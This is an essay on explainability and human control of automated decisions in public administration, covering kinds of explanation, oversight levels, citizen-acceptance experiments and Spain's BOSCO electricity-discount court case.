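# Explainability and human control of automated decisions in public administration

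## Automated administrative decisions, explanation and control: the terms and the question

An administrative decision is one in which a public authority settles a person's right, benefit, duty or permit in an individual case, such as how much tax a household owes or how many hours of care a pensioner receives. Software often helps officials make these decisions. Sometimes it produces the result without any official judging the case, which makes the result an automated decision. Lawyers, computer scientists and scholars of public administration disagree about how people can keep control of automated decisions, and about how far control requires explainability, the property of a system that lets people find out why it produced a given result.

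In an invented case, Marta Lind moves to a new flat and applies online for a resident's parking permit. The city's by-law gives a permit to anyone who lives in the zone, owns a car that the vehicle register lists at the same address, and belongs to a household with fewer than two permits. The software checks the registers and within a minute sends her a refusal: "You do not meet the conditions." She has done everything the by-law asks of her, including reporting her move on time, but the vehicle register takes up to three months to enter a new address and still lists the old one. The by-law also lets an official grant a permit to someone who does not meet the conditions if a refusal would cause hardship. That clause gives the official discretion, which is the freedom the law leaves to choose among lawful outcomes.

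### What the software can record

Marta will want to know why, and the explanation anyone can give her depends on how the software works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes according to what officials and citizens can do with them. Three broad kinds are enough here: software whose rules a person wrote, models that derive their rules from past cases, and language models.

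If the city's programmers wrote the by-law's three conditions into code, the system can keep a complete record of each decision: every input and the register it came from, the version of the rules in force that day, and the outcome of each condition. Even with a complete record, thousands of intersecting rules can be more than any person can follow, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, and a perfectly clear rule can work badly in practice. They imagine a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment and so denies them to women on maternity leave. Each woman's record would be accurate, but nobody could see the pattern from one record alone.

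Now suppose that the city instead trained a model on old permits, some of which it had later withdrawn for misuse. The model gives every application a risk score, and the software refuses any application that scores above 50. Nobody wrote the rule that produces the score, but in a simple model an expert can still read it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect with a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, and auditors can inspect the weights. With a deep neural network, the record holds the inputs, the score and the model version, but even experts cannot meaningfully inspect how the model got from the inputs to the score, and any explanation is an approximation made afterwards. With either kind of model, the reason for the score is a pattern in past cases. A weight can show that mismatched addresses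 were associated with misuse, but not that the law allows the city to refuse a permit on that ground.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A city could use one to propose the decision and draft the letter. The record can contain the instructions, Marta's application, the documents supplied and the model's output, which may include fluent reasons. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such reasons are not guaranteed to reflect the actual basis of the decision, but that their persuasive tone can make them look authoritative. An outside company has usually trained the model, so the city cannot fully inspect how it came to behave as it does.

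### Four kinds of explanation

A rule trace lists the conditions that the software tested and whether each was met. For Marta, one line would be enough: "Condition 2, car registered at applicant's address: fails; vehicle register has 14 Mill Street, application has 3 Harbour Road." This form of explanation is old. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) cites an example from the literature on early rule-based systems, in which a tax cut is appropriate because its preconditions, high inflation and trade deficits, are both present.

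A feature attribution gives each input a number showing how much it raised or lowered the model's result. Marta's attribution under the scoring model might read: "Starting score 30; address mismatch +25; two unpaid fines +15; ten years in the city −10; total 60." These numbers are the calculation itself if the model simply adds points, but an estimate of what happened inside the model if it is opaque.

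Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned *p′* with different values for those variables and everything else unchanged. Ideally, the change in values is as small as possible. In their example, a loan applicant is refused with an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan with £45,000. They proposed the method to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without requiring an explanation of how the model works internally.

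Marta's letter could say: "If you had had no unpaid fines, you would have received the permit." That is true, since her score would have been 45. She would also have received it if the two addresses had matched, with a score of 35. The first explanation would lead her to pay her fines but leave the outdated address uncorrected. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat this as a general weakness. Many counterfactuals hold at once, and an authority that chooses which one to send may choose the one that suits it. The counterfactuals that help a person next time concern things she can change, while those that help her challenge a past decision often concern things she cannot, such as race or age. Checking for forbidden grounds also takes many tests, because a decision may change only when several of these features change together. Five such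 features give 31 combinations to test.

For plain data errors, Huang and Grote recommend the much simpler step of showing people the record held about them and asking whether it is correct. This seems right, and it would have solved Marta's problem before the refusal went out. It does not help someone whose data are correct but whose case the rule handles badly.

A statement of reasons consists of the facts and legal rules that an authority gives to justify a decision to the person concerned. Marta's could read: "We refuse your application under section 4(b) of the parking by-law because the vehicle register lists your car at 14 Mill Street, outside the zone." A trace describes how the software reached its result, while in a statement of reasons the authority claims that the law supports that result. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with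 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI, makes the same distinction between descriptive explainability and what it calls normative explainability or justifiability. One expert said that a descriptive explanation does not justify that a decision "is correct, accurate, and legit". If the code follows the by-law faithfully, a rule trace supplies most of a statement of reasons. A feature attribution does not, because no by-law assigns 25 points to an address mismatch.

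### How much an official does

Human involvement is how much an official does in the individual case. For parking permits it could take any of these forms:

- An official reads the application and decides alone.
- An official decides after looking at advice from the software, such as a risk score.
- The software prepares the decision, and an official approves it or replaces it with a different one (an override).
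- The software decides, and officials check a sample afterwards, say one refusal in fifty.
- The software decides, and no official looks at the case unless the applicant complains.

Many authorities mix these. A city might use a hybrid system in which software grants the clear applications and passes every hardship request to an official. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparison of national legal systems, Ferrari Zumbini argues that administrative law now needs the categories human, automated and hybrid alongside its older division between decisions that the law fully determines and decisions that involve discretion. She also distinguishes supervision by its timing. Officials may test software before it is introduced, monitor it while it runs, or review its output, so someone may have examined the program even though no official handled Marta's case.

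An official's involvement does not mean much on its own either. An official who approves three hundred prepared refusals a day may do so without examining them. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, makes this more likely. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an overseer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, knowledge of when and how to act, enough self-control to carry the action out, and the intention to prevent the harm. An explanation can improve her knowledge, but it will not give her the power to change the outcome or the time to review each case. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the result of bad design as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

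### The four parts of control

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when it creates risks, where an intervention may be anything from correcting one output to redesigning the system. Human control, meaning people's ability to notice a wrong decision, find its cause, correct the decision and change the system that made it, is similar. But it treats finding the cause as a separate task, because the city can give Marta her permit without learning what went wrong.

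Marta is best placed to notice the error because she knows where she lives, but she needs to see the facts the software used. An official who approves refusals sees only what is on the screen, and unless it shows the two addresses side by side, Marta's refusal looks like any other. An auditor can notice a pattern that neither of them can see, such as the city refusing people who have just moved far more often than everyone else. To find it, the auditor needs counts of decisions but no explanation of any single one.

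Explanation is most needed when someone disputes a decision. To find the cause of the problem in Marta's case, the official who handles her complaint needs the rule trace, with the source and date of each input. Ferrari Zumbini calls this requirement traceability, the ability to reconstruct the steps by which an algorithm reached an outcome, and compares the algorithm's logs to the minutes and files of a paper procedure. If the dispute goes further, a court or auditor may need the code, or the model and its test results.

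Correcting a decision requires less information. An official with the power to override can look at Marta's proof of address and grant the permit, whatever the software did. Marta needs only enough information to get a review started. For Huang and Grote, contesting a decision requires evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is well short of proof. A court needs the statement of reasons because it tests the facts and the legal ground.

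Changing the system here means making the software ask for a document whenever the two registers disagree. The people who maintain it need to know the cause and how many applicants it affects. Gaube and colleagues place this work in separate layers of oversight, in which developers monitor the system's aggregate behaviour, compliance officers enforce legal and contractual obligations, and neither replaces the person who checks outputs as they appear. One applicant's complaint rarely reaches the developers or compliance officers. The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed thought individual challenges mainly helped the individual, and expected more change from people who contest a pattern of decisions together.

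### Sensitivity, and the question

How much explanation and human control a decision needs presumably depends on its sensitivity, meaning how much a wrong decision can harm the person, how hard it is to reverse, and how much judgement the case needs. The refusal of Marta's parking permit is low on all three. She pays for street parking for some weeks and then gets her permit.

The stakes of a decision, how easily it can be reversed and how much judgement it requires can vary independently. Suppose a woman from outside the parking zone drives in every evening to look after her father and asks for a permit under the hardship clause. The stakes are moderate and the city can reverse a refusal within days, but the decision depends almost entirely on judgement. Stopping a housing benefit at a fixed income limit requires no judgement, yet a family that loses the benefit by mistake may lose its home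 before an appeal succeeds, and back payment will not restore the tenancy. Harm also varies between people who receive the same decision. A night nurse with no bus home may have to give up her job if she is refused a parking permit, and the application form has no field where she can explain this.

Discretion is also harder to locate than the definition suggests. Ferrari Zumbini argues that when an authority automates a decision that involves judgement, it exercises that judgement earlier, when the system is designed. A hospital that ranks its waiting list by software has to fix the weights of age and severity once, for all future patients. In Marta's city, her refusal looks mechanical because somebody chose 50 as the cut-off for the risk score months earlier.

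Some surveys suggest that citizens accept less human involvement when little is at stake. This acceptance does not show that an official can check the decision or that the person affected can contest it. If no official looks at Marta's application, she is the first person who could notice the mistake, and she has only what the system and the city send her. On this view, explainability matters more as human involvement shrinks. But the city has other means of control. It can show applicants their data before it decides, have an official judge every complaint afresh without regard to the software, and count refusals by group. None of these measures requires knowing why the software produced its result. They might be enough for parking permits, although whoever had to repair the system would be partly guessing. If citizens accept less human involvement in low-sensitivity cases, does control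 over those decisions depend on explainability? And is a good explanation enough when one is available?

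## What citizens accept: experiments on human involvement and on reasons

An experiment on permits provides some support for the idea that citizens accept less human involvement when little is at stake, though the support is weaker than it first appears. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between imaginary systems for processing applications. All the systems used an algorithm, but they differed in how much of the decision they left to an official and in other features such as accuracy and cost.

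### Visas and parking permits

Every respondent chose between systems that the Home Office, the British interior ministry, might use to decide on work visas. They also chose between systems for residents' parking permits, for which the researchers split them at random into two groups. One group read that the council gave permits according to location and had limited discretion. The other read that it gave them according to need and caring responsibilities and had wide discretion. Marta Lind's application would fall under the location policy, and the request from the woman who drives in every evening to look after her father would fall under the policy on need.

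In each task a respondent saw five pairs of systems and picked one system from each pair. The researchers set each feature randomly and independently, so an accurate system was no more likely than an inaccurate one to be cheap or to allow appeals. They could then estimate a feature's effect by comparing how often respondents chose systems with it and without it, averaged over the other features. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

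| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking, limited discretion | Parking, large discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 99% instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Official's share of the decision 25% instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4* |
| Official's share 50% instead of none | +3* | +1 | +1 |
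| Official's share 75% instead of none | +4 | +3* | +1 |

Asterisks mark estimates that are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the 1-point differences are not significant. Human involvement mattered to respondents, but not much. In the visa task, a right of appeal mattered about twice as much as the largest human share tested, and 99% accuracy mattered more than four times as much. Respondents also rated each system's fairness on a seven-point scale. Human involvement had a small effect on these ratings for visas and no detectable effect for parking.

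Respondents preferred to limit the official's share to 25% only in the parking task with large discretion. This is a poor basis for a general claim about low stakes. Both parking tasks concerned the same kind of permit, and respondents leaned weakly towards the largest human share when the council had limited discretion. The task with large discretion was the more sensitive of the two, because its policy on need required more judgement and a refusal would probably hurt a carer more than someone who wants to park near home. The difference was also only 4 points and barely significant, and respondents still preferred some human involvement to none.

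People may want officials to do less where there is more to judge because they worry about human bias too. The researchers' university suggests this in its summary of the experiment, University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, adding that citizens favour AI where officials seem to have too much discretion. This is plausible, since a council employee might favour a friend by judging their caring duties especially pressing, but the experiment did not ask respondents for their reasons.

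The wording of the options is also ambiguous. Respondents read that an administrator processes the application "with 75% of the decision made by the computer algorithm". This could mean that the algorithm decides three cases in four, or that it makes most of the decision in each case, and an official's chances of catching a mistake are quite different under the two readings. Even the option with no human share had an administrator processing the application. Every option also included the algorithm, so the experiment does not show how people would compare any of them with a purely human procedure.

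Horvath and colleagues had also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's bad features, but they found little sign of this. The penalty for a £100 parking permit shrank by about 7 points under limited discretion when officials made most of the decision, but respondents minded inaccuracy about as much however large the official's role was. Respondents do not seem to have expected the official to make up for a poor algorithm.

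Human involvement mattered more to some respondents than to others. Those who prefer dealing with an office in person or by phone chose visa systems with no human share 47% of the time and systems with a 75% human share 54% of the time. Human involvement did not affect the choices of those who prefer to use an app. Knowledge of AI, measured with a short quiz, made no significant difference.

### Four ways to divide the work

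Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, described the official's part more concretely. They recruited 1,598 people in the US through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about one procedure in three settings: police deciding where to deploy officers against violent crime, a board admitting pupils to a school, and an immigration officer assigning refugees to places where they are likely to find work. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, with these average results:

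- An official always makes their own analysis as well as looking at the algorithm's, and then decides: 5.20.
- An official analyses the case and decides without an algorithm: 4.89.
- An official decides, but usually relies on the algorithm alone and only sometimes makes their own analysis: 4.84.
- The algorithm decides, and no official can override it: 4.64.

Every average is above the midpoint of the scale, and the highest and lowest differ by only about half a point. The scores of 4.89 and 4.84 do not differ significantly, so participants seem to have found an official who usually relies on the algorithm about as fair as a procedure in which someone examines every case. This matters for control, because such an official is hardly better able to catch a mistake than one who approves three hundred prepared refusals a day. There may still be a difference in perceived fairness, though, and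 for school admissions participants rated the official who usually follows the algorithm lower than the board deciding alone (4.86 against 5.15).

Participants also rated the procedure in which an official and an algorithm both analyse every case as the most accurate, which partly explains its advantage over the official alone. Perceived accuracy does not explain the dislike of full automation. Participants expected the algorithm alone to be about as accurate as the official alone, and the difference in perceived fairness remained when the researchers held perceived accuracy constant. Reducing errors would therefore not remove all of the objection to automated decisions.

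People's opinion of the officials also matters. In the policing scenario, an officer alone scored 4.51, almost the same as the algorithm alone at 4.50. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest this may reflect a loss of trust in the American police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

All three scenarios involve weighty decisions, so the ratings cannot show whether people would care less about human involvement in decisions about parking permits. The researchers also deliberately described the algorithm vaguely, reasoning that the public would rarely know more about a real one. Participants therefore judged the procedures without knowing whether anyone could explain a result. The sample was also far from typical, as 63% were men and a large majority had a college degree.

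Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how a city detects illegal holiday rentals, a case in which people are suspected of breaking a rule. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers and then ran an experiment with 223 respondents. Respondents thought a hybrid system had more ability and benevolence than a fully automated one, and probably also more integrity. The perceived ability and integrity of the decision-maker predicted how fair they found the process.

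The researchers also varied whether the model followed rules or estimated probabilities, and whether its data were public. Neither had a detectable effect of its own on perceived integrity. One would expect the type of model to matter if respondents had been rating how well people could check the system.

Evidence for the advantage of hybrid systems is also mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people found a hybrid system no fairer than a fully automated one. In both experiments a human supervised the algorithm, though in one only when the algorithm's confidence was low. However, Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) found that people in the UK prefer AI to support public decisions rather than make them alone.

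### Whether the stakes make a difference

Few experiments have varied the stakes directly, and their results conflict. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo, Helberger and colleagues, 2020) compared human and automated decisions in several fields. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's summary, people generally found the two about equally fair, but rated automated decisions as fairer when the consequences were severe. One comparison was between a parking fine and a prosecutor's decision to bring criminal charges. The higher fairness rating for severe cases is the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted more human involvement as the stakes rose.

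Other studies have also found a preference for automation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) in which students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021), Black participants preferred red-light cameras to police officers after seeing a picture that suggested their local force had few Black members. In both cases, people compared the software with particular humans they had some reason to distrust.

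Other researchers found no effect of stakes. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports an experiment on loans in which perceived fairness showed no detectable difference between applicants who wanted to buy a home and those who wanted to pay for a holiday. The experiment concerned a lender rather than a public authority, but the stakes clearly differed between the two cases.

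*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test in public administration. In the study, 43 people used a self-service kiosk while a researcher behind the scenes played the part of the AI. Each person renewed an identity card and applied for social housing under one of three arrangements: AI alone, AI with human supervision, or a human with advice from AI. Neither the stakes nor the arrangement had a significant effect on the measurements. With about 14 people in each arrangement, only a large effect would have been detectable, so this is weak evidence that there is none.

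The interviews are more informative, because they brought out wishes that a questionnaire on fairness would probably have missed. Participants valued human involvement but wanted it to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They wanted a conversation before the decision, to describe their circumstances, and another afterwards, to help them appeal. Both conversations would help someone notice and correct a mistake.

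Sensitivity also includes how much judgement a case needs, and the evidence on this is mixed. Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees considered a human decision fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify and an algorithm fairer for simple ones. This fits the common intuition, but the British respondents wanted officials to be less involved in decisions about parking permits based on need. None of these experiments varied how hard a decision is to reverse. Horvath and colleagues came closest by varying the right of appeal, but a successful appeal may not undo the damage.

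So the claim that citizens accept less human involvement in low-sensitivity cases holds at best for some decisions and some groups of people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a literature review that similarly found that perceived fairness depends on the field, the task and its stakes. The review's data came almost exclusively from Western democracies.

### People who depend on the decision

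Most respondents in these experiments were judging decisions about other people. UK residents do not apply for British work visas, and few of the MTurk participants can have been refugees. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked what difference being a welfare claimant makes to people's views on AI use. They ran three surveys in the US and the UK, with 3,249 participants in total.

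In the first survey, 987 people in the US compared a public servant who would take eight weeks over a welfare claim with an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 per cent more people. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). On average, respondents who answered for themselves would trade 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved. In a second survey of 1,462 people in the UK, about half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, the figure was 5 points. When the program was exactly as fast and as accurate as the public servant, UK respondents still slightly preferred the public servant.

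Within these averages, people who claim benefits were less willing to let the AI decide than people who do not, by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. The gap is modest, but it ran in the same direction for every combination of speed and accuracy in both surveys. Only about a fifth of the representative US sample received benefits, so an authority that consults the general public will mostly hear from people who do not receive them.

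Non-claimants also cannot be relied on to speak for claimants. Dong and colleagues asked some participants to answer as a member of the other group would. In the UK, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for good guesses, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were not significantly wrong. In the US, both groups misjudged each other.

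The third survey, of 800 people in the US, helps to explain the difference. Participants chose between pairs of AI programs with different waiting times and error rates. Claimants gave nearly as much weight to accuracy as non-claimants did, but only about half as much to speed. Governments often justify automation by the need to get money to people quickly, but claimants seem to value speed less than others suppose.

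Much of this evidence is also fairly old for such a fast-changing technology. Horvath and colleagues collected their data in December 2019. Dong and colleagues ran their first two surveys in February and September 2022, according to an earlier version of their paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024). Few respondents would have used a language model by then, and their attitudes may have shifted in either direction since.

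### What reasons add

If people dislike automated decisions partly for reasons other than accuracy, an authority might make these decisions more acceptable by explaining them. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read official letters in three cases: a refugee who wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a place in a bilingual daycare centre, and a student applying for a master's programme. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

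The researchers varied the reasons given for the decision. In the daycare case, some participants read only that the city could not offer a place. Others read a letter adding that the city allocates places under the "applicable regulations", which gives the mother no information. A fuller version described the general criteria, such as the capacity of the centres she had chosen. The remaining two versions also addressed her own case. One explained that the centres she had named had no free place. The other gave a counterfactual explanation, that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

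Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the treatment from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows the gain in this average over a letter without reasons, pooled across the three cases.

| What the letter adds | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
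| The criteria and a counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria and why this case failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Without reasons, participants rated automated decisions 0.58 points lower than decisions by officials. With reasons about the individual case, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. It was no longer significant for the refugee and the student, but some of it remained for daycare. This is the best evidence here that the public will accept reasons as compensation for a lack of human involvement. The effect of giving reasons was considerably larger than any effect Horvath and colleagues found for transparency, although the two experiments measured different things.

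Overall, participants did not rate the direct explanation and the counterfactual significantly differently. In the mother's case, however, they preferred the direct explanation, which told her that the centres were full, presumably because the counterfactual comes close to blaming her for wanting a place within walking distance.

However, Henning and Langenbach used idealised letters. The text was the same for officials and software, and in each case a clear criterion led directly to the result. They acknowledge that the results might differ for decisions that are more complex or require discretion. No participant read a feature attribution, so the ratings cannot show whether a list of weights would have the same effect.

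Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared explanation with access to the algorithm in two cases, a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and to some extent it also raised trust in the human decision-maker. The effects differed between the two cases, so what works for visas may not work for fraud. The small effect of transparency in the British permit experiment is consistent with the stronger effect of explanation, since the information offered there described how the algorithm works in general, and an applicant who has just been refused presumably wants to know about her own case.

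Making an explanation interactive seems to add little. Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2025), in *From Explaining to Engaging*, showed 562 people a child-welfare decision by an AI system. Some read a fixed explanation, some could reorder the factors in the decision, and some could ask questions. These differences had no significant effect on perceived fairness or on willingness to adopt the system. The content of the explanation mattered more, as did people's existing attitudes to AI. Asking questions might well help a real applicant find a mistake, but the experiment did not measure that.

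### Accepting a decision and noticing an error

Respondents read a description of a procedure, or a letter to an invented applicant, and rated how fair it seemed. None of these ratings measured whether anyone could detect a mistake. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants did not learn the outcome of any case.

Henning and Langenbach's letter about applicable regulations shows how a reason can make a decision more acceptable without making it easier to control. Suppose the city added to Marta's refusal: "We issue permits under the applicable regulations." If the German results carry over, readers would find the letter somewhat fairer, but Marta would still not know that the vehicle register lists her old address. Readers would probably rate a letter that mentioned the address higher, and it would also let her see the mistake. To that extent, people prefer the more useful letter. But when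 an official had signed the letter to the student, participants found individual reasons no fairer than the sentence about applicable regulations.

Henning and Langenbach did not compare correct decisions with incorrect ones, so their results cannot show whether reasons also make people accept wrong decisions. Their participants could not check whether the daycare centres were really full, and would presumably have given a false statement in the same words the same rating. A real applicant can sometimes check, as Marta could if her letter gave the old address. The mother does not know how many places are free, so a specific reason may reassure her even though she cannot check it. Whether reasons help people notice mistakes therefore depends a good deal on whether they concern facts that the applicant knows.

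Researchers study perceived fairness partly because people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to comply with its results. Compliance is a benefit when the decision is right, but it can keep a mistake in place when the decision is wrong. If a well-written letter persuades Marta not to complain, nobody may find out about the address. This is conjecture, since none of these experiments counted complaints, but it is a reason for an authority to be careful about treating higher acceptance as proof that its explanations work.

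Citizens care about control, at least when they can compare systems with and without it. In the British permit experiment, systems without an appeal did 9 to 12 points worse than systems with one. Dong and colleagues told some of their UK participants that people could seek redress for an unfair rejection. Those participants believed it, but it had no significant effect on whether they preferred the AI program or the public servant. The two results are compatible, because people may want a right of appeal in any automated system even if that right doesn't make them prefer automation to an official.

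A better test would give participants the applicant's file along with the letter, plant an error in half the files, and vary the reasons. Researchers could record whether participants noticed the error, whether they would appeal, and how fair they thought the decision was. If individual reasons led to more appeals against wrong decisions and fewer against correct ones, they would support both acceptance and control. If they reduced both kinds of appeal equally, they would mainly be calming people down. Researchers have run similar experiments with officials who receive advice from software, but officials can use their training and a case file to spot a bad recommendation, and people who receive a decision letter usually lack both.

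## Spain's electricity discount: a small benefit decided by software

When people in Spain apply for the *bono social*, a discount on household electricity bills, their electricity supplier enters their details into a government program called BOSCO. The program indicates only whether they qualify, and applicants do not get a letter with reasons. In 2019 Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public authorities, reported that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. Civio was already trying to obtain the program's source code, the instructions written by its developers, and the dispute reached Spain's Supreme Court.

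### The discount and the program

The rules for the discount are simple, and the Supreme Court summarised them in its judgment on the case, Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025). Vulnerable consumers get 35 per cent off the energy charge in a regulated tariff, and severely vulnerable consumers, who have lower incomes, get 50 per cent. On an energy charge of €40 a month, that is €14 or €20. People can qualify by having a low income. The limit in Curenergía's *Social Bonus*, a supplier's guide for customers, works out at €12,600 a year for someone living alone and €23,520 for a couple with two children. Large families qualify whatever their income, and so do pensioners who receive the minimum retirement or permanent-disability pension.

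None of this requires judgement, and the sums are modest. But the people concerned are poor, and the discount also gives them some protection against disconnection if they fall behind with their bills. A household that is wrongly refused can lose that protection as well as the €14 a month.

A 2009 law subsidised the electricity bills of about five million poor households, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*. The government later tightened the rules and made everyone register again by the end of 2018. Civio's *being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries, though the previous government had expected 2.5 million. AlgorithmWatch reported that half a million people who might have been eligible were refused. These figures do not measure BOSCO's mistakes, since Civio also blamed the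 complicated procedure and the lack of information about refusals.

A ministerial order sets out the procedure. The supplier collects the application and supporting documents and enters the details into BOSCO, which checks them against official databases, including those of the tax agency. Within five working days, the supplier sees a line stating whether the applicant meets the requirements. BOSCO displays no reason when it finds that an applicant does not qualify. If it cannot carry out the check, it does display a reason, and the supplier rejects the application and passes that reason on.

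The state described BOSCO as a mere tool, and the first court to hear the case agreed that an administrative body made the decision. But the Supreme Court found that in practice, suppliers pass on a result they have to follow. Spain's data protection agency had also classified BOSCO's result as an automated decision in 2024. No official looks at the individual case. The supplier's employee who handles it can't change the result or see the data behind it.

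### Civio's findings

Civio identified two errors in BOSCO. The program refused the discount to widows who were entitled to it, and it asked large families for consent that the law did not require. Civio found these errors without the source code, though the judgment does not explain how. The ministry gave Civio a "functional analysis" of what the program does and a set of test cases showing how it would respond to applicants in different situations. Civio probably found the errors by comparing documents like these with the legal rules.

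The example of an invented applicant, Carmen Ruiz, shows how the first error could arise. She lives alone on a widow's pension of €9,800 a year. Her pension does not qualify her automatically, but her income is below €12,600, so she is entitled to the discount. Suppose the programmers made BOSCO apply the pension test to every pensioner but forgot to make it apply the income test to those who failed. BOSCO would then refuse Carmen and every widow like her. The real fault may have been different, but with any fault of this kind, Carmen would receive the same short message as an applicant whose income is too high.

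Carmen can complain to the consumer services, but she has little besides the result on which to base a complaint. The Supreme Court accepted that a supplier does not need to know why an applicant failed. But it objected that applicants had no other way to find out, which made complaints less effective and errors in the program harder to detect.

No court has confirmed the two errors. The first court thought the ministry's documents showed that BOSCO worked correctly, and called the allegation unfounded. It added that an incomplete check was not a refusal, because the applicant would have a chance to send in more documents. This seems to conflict with the ministerial order as the Supreme Court quotes it, under which the supplier rejects the application. The Supreme Court recorded the errors as Civio's claim and did not rule on them, because the case was about access to the code.

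### Seven years of litigation

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that would show how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain, so Civio complained to the transparency council, which reviews such refusals. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. It dismissed the ministry's security objections because the ministry had hardly argued for them, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code.

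Civio went to court to obtain the code and lost in 2021 and again on appeal in 2024. By then the state had a more detailed security argument. A government IT official warned that attackers who could read the code might find a weakness nobody else knew about and exploit it unnoticed. They might get data on applicants' incomes or disabilities, identify victims of gender violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

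The state also argued that nobody needed the code to check a refusal. The law sets the conditions for the discount, so an applicant who thinks BOSCO is wrong can prove that she meets them without showing what went wrong inside the program.

In September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo ordered the state to give Civio the code. The court rejected Civio's argument that BOSCO's code is a translation of the law, which nobody can own, and held that copyright protects it like any other computer program. But under Spain's transparency act, copyright is only one interest to weigh against the public's interest in access. Copyright exists mainly so that creators can recover their investment, which matters little when the state has written a program to carry out its own legislation. The state could also limit the risk of misuse by requiring Civio to keep the code confidential.

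The court could not reopen the finding that disclosure would create some security risk. But it pointed out that the state's own experts had said disclosing any program's code carries this risk. If that were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public system. The lower courts had not weighed the risk against anything. Disclosure can also make a program safer, because outsiders find weaknesses that its developers missed. Spain had itself published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

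The court also found that the documents Civio already had were not enough. A description of what a program is supposed to do does not prove that the program does it, and an automated error recurs in every similar case. The court called the explainability of public software an indispensable condition of accountability.

Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, calls the judgment a turning point. It may well be one in Spanish law, and the transparency council had already changed its position on access to public algorithms before the court ruled. But according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, the state had still not handed over the code at the end of that year, and enforcing the judgment was one of Civio's aims for 2026. Delays like this are common. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional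 and local level. The judgment also did not establish whether anyone had corrected the treatment of widows and large families.

### What would have exposed the errors

A programmer who read the source code alongside the law would have found both errors. Reading the code is also the best way to find errors that nobody suspects, which is why Civio still wants it. This check suits BOSCO because its code is meant to reproduce legal rules, so each step should have a counterpart in the law. A model that learned its rules from past cases would have no such counterparts. Even with BOSCO's code, Civio could not tell whether the tax agency has the right income for Carmen, and it would have to be sure that it had received the version in use.

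A published list of the program's rules would be much easier to read. The legal conditions are already public, and Carmen could work out from them that she qualifies, but she has no list of what BOSCO actually tests. A lawyer who compared that list with the law would notice the unnecessary consent almost immediately. The list would reveal the widows' problem if the mistake was in the design, but not if a programmer had implemented a correct design badly.

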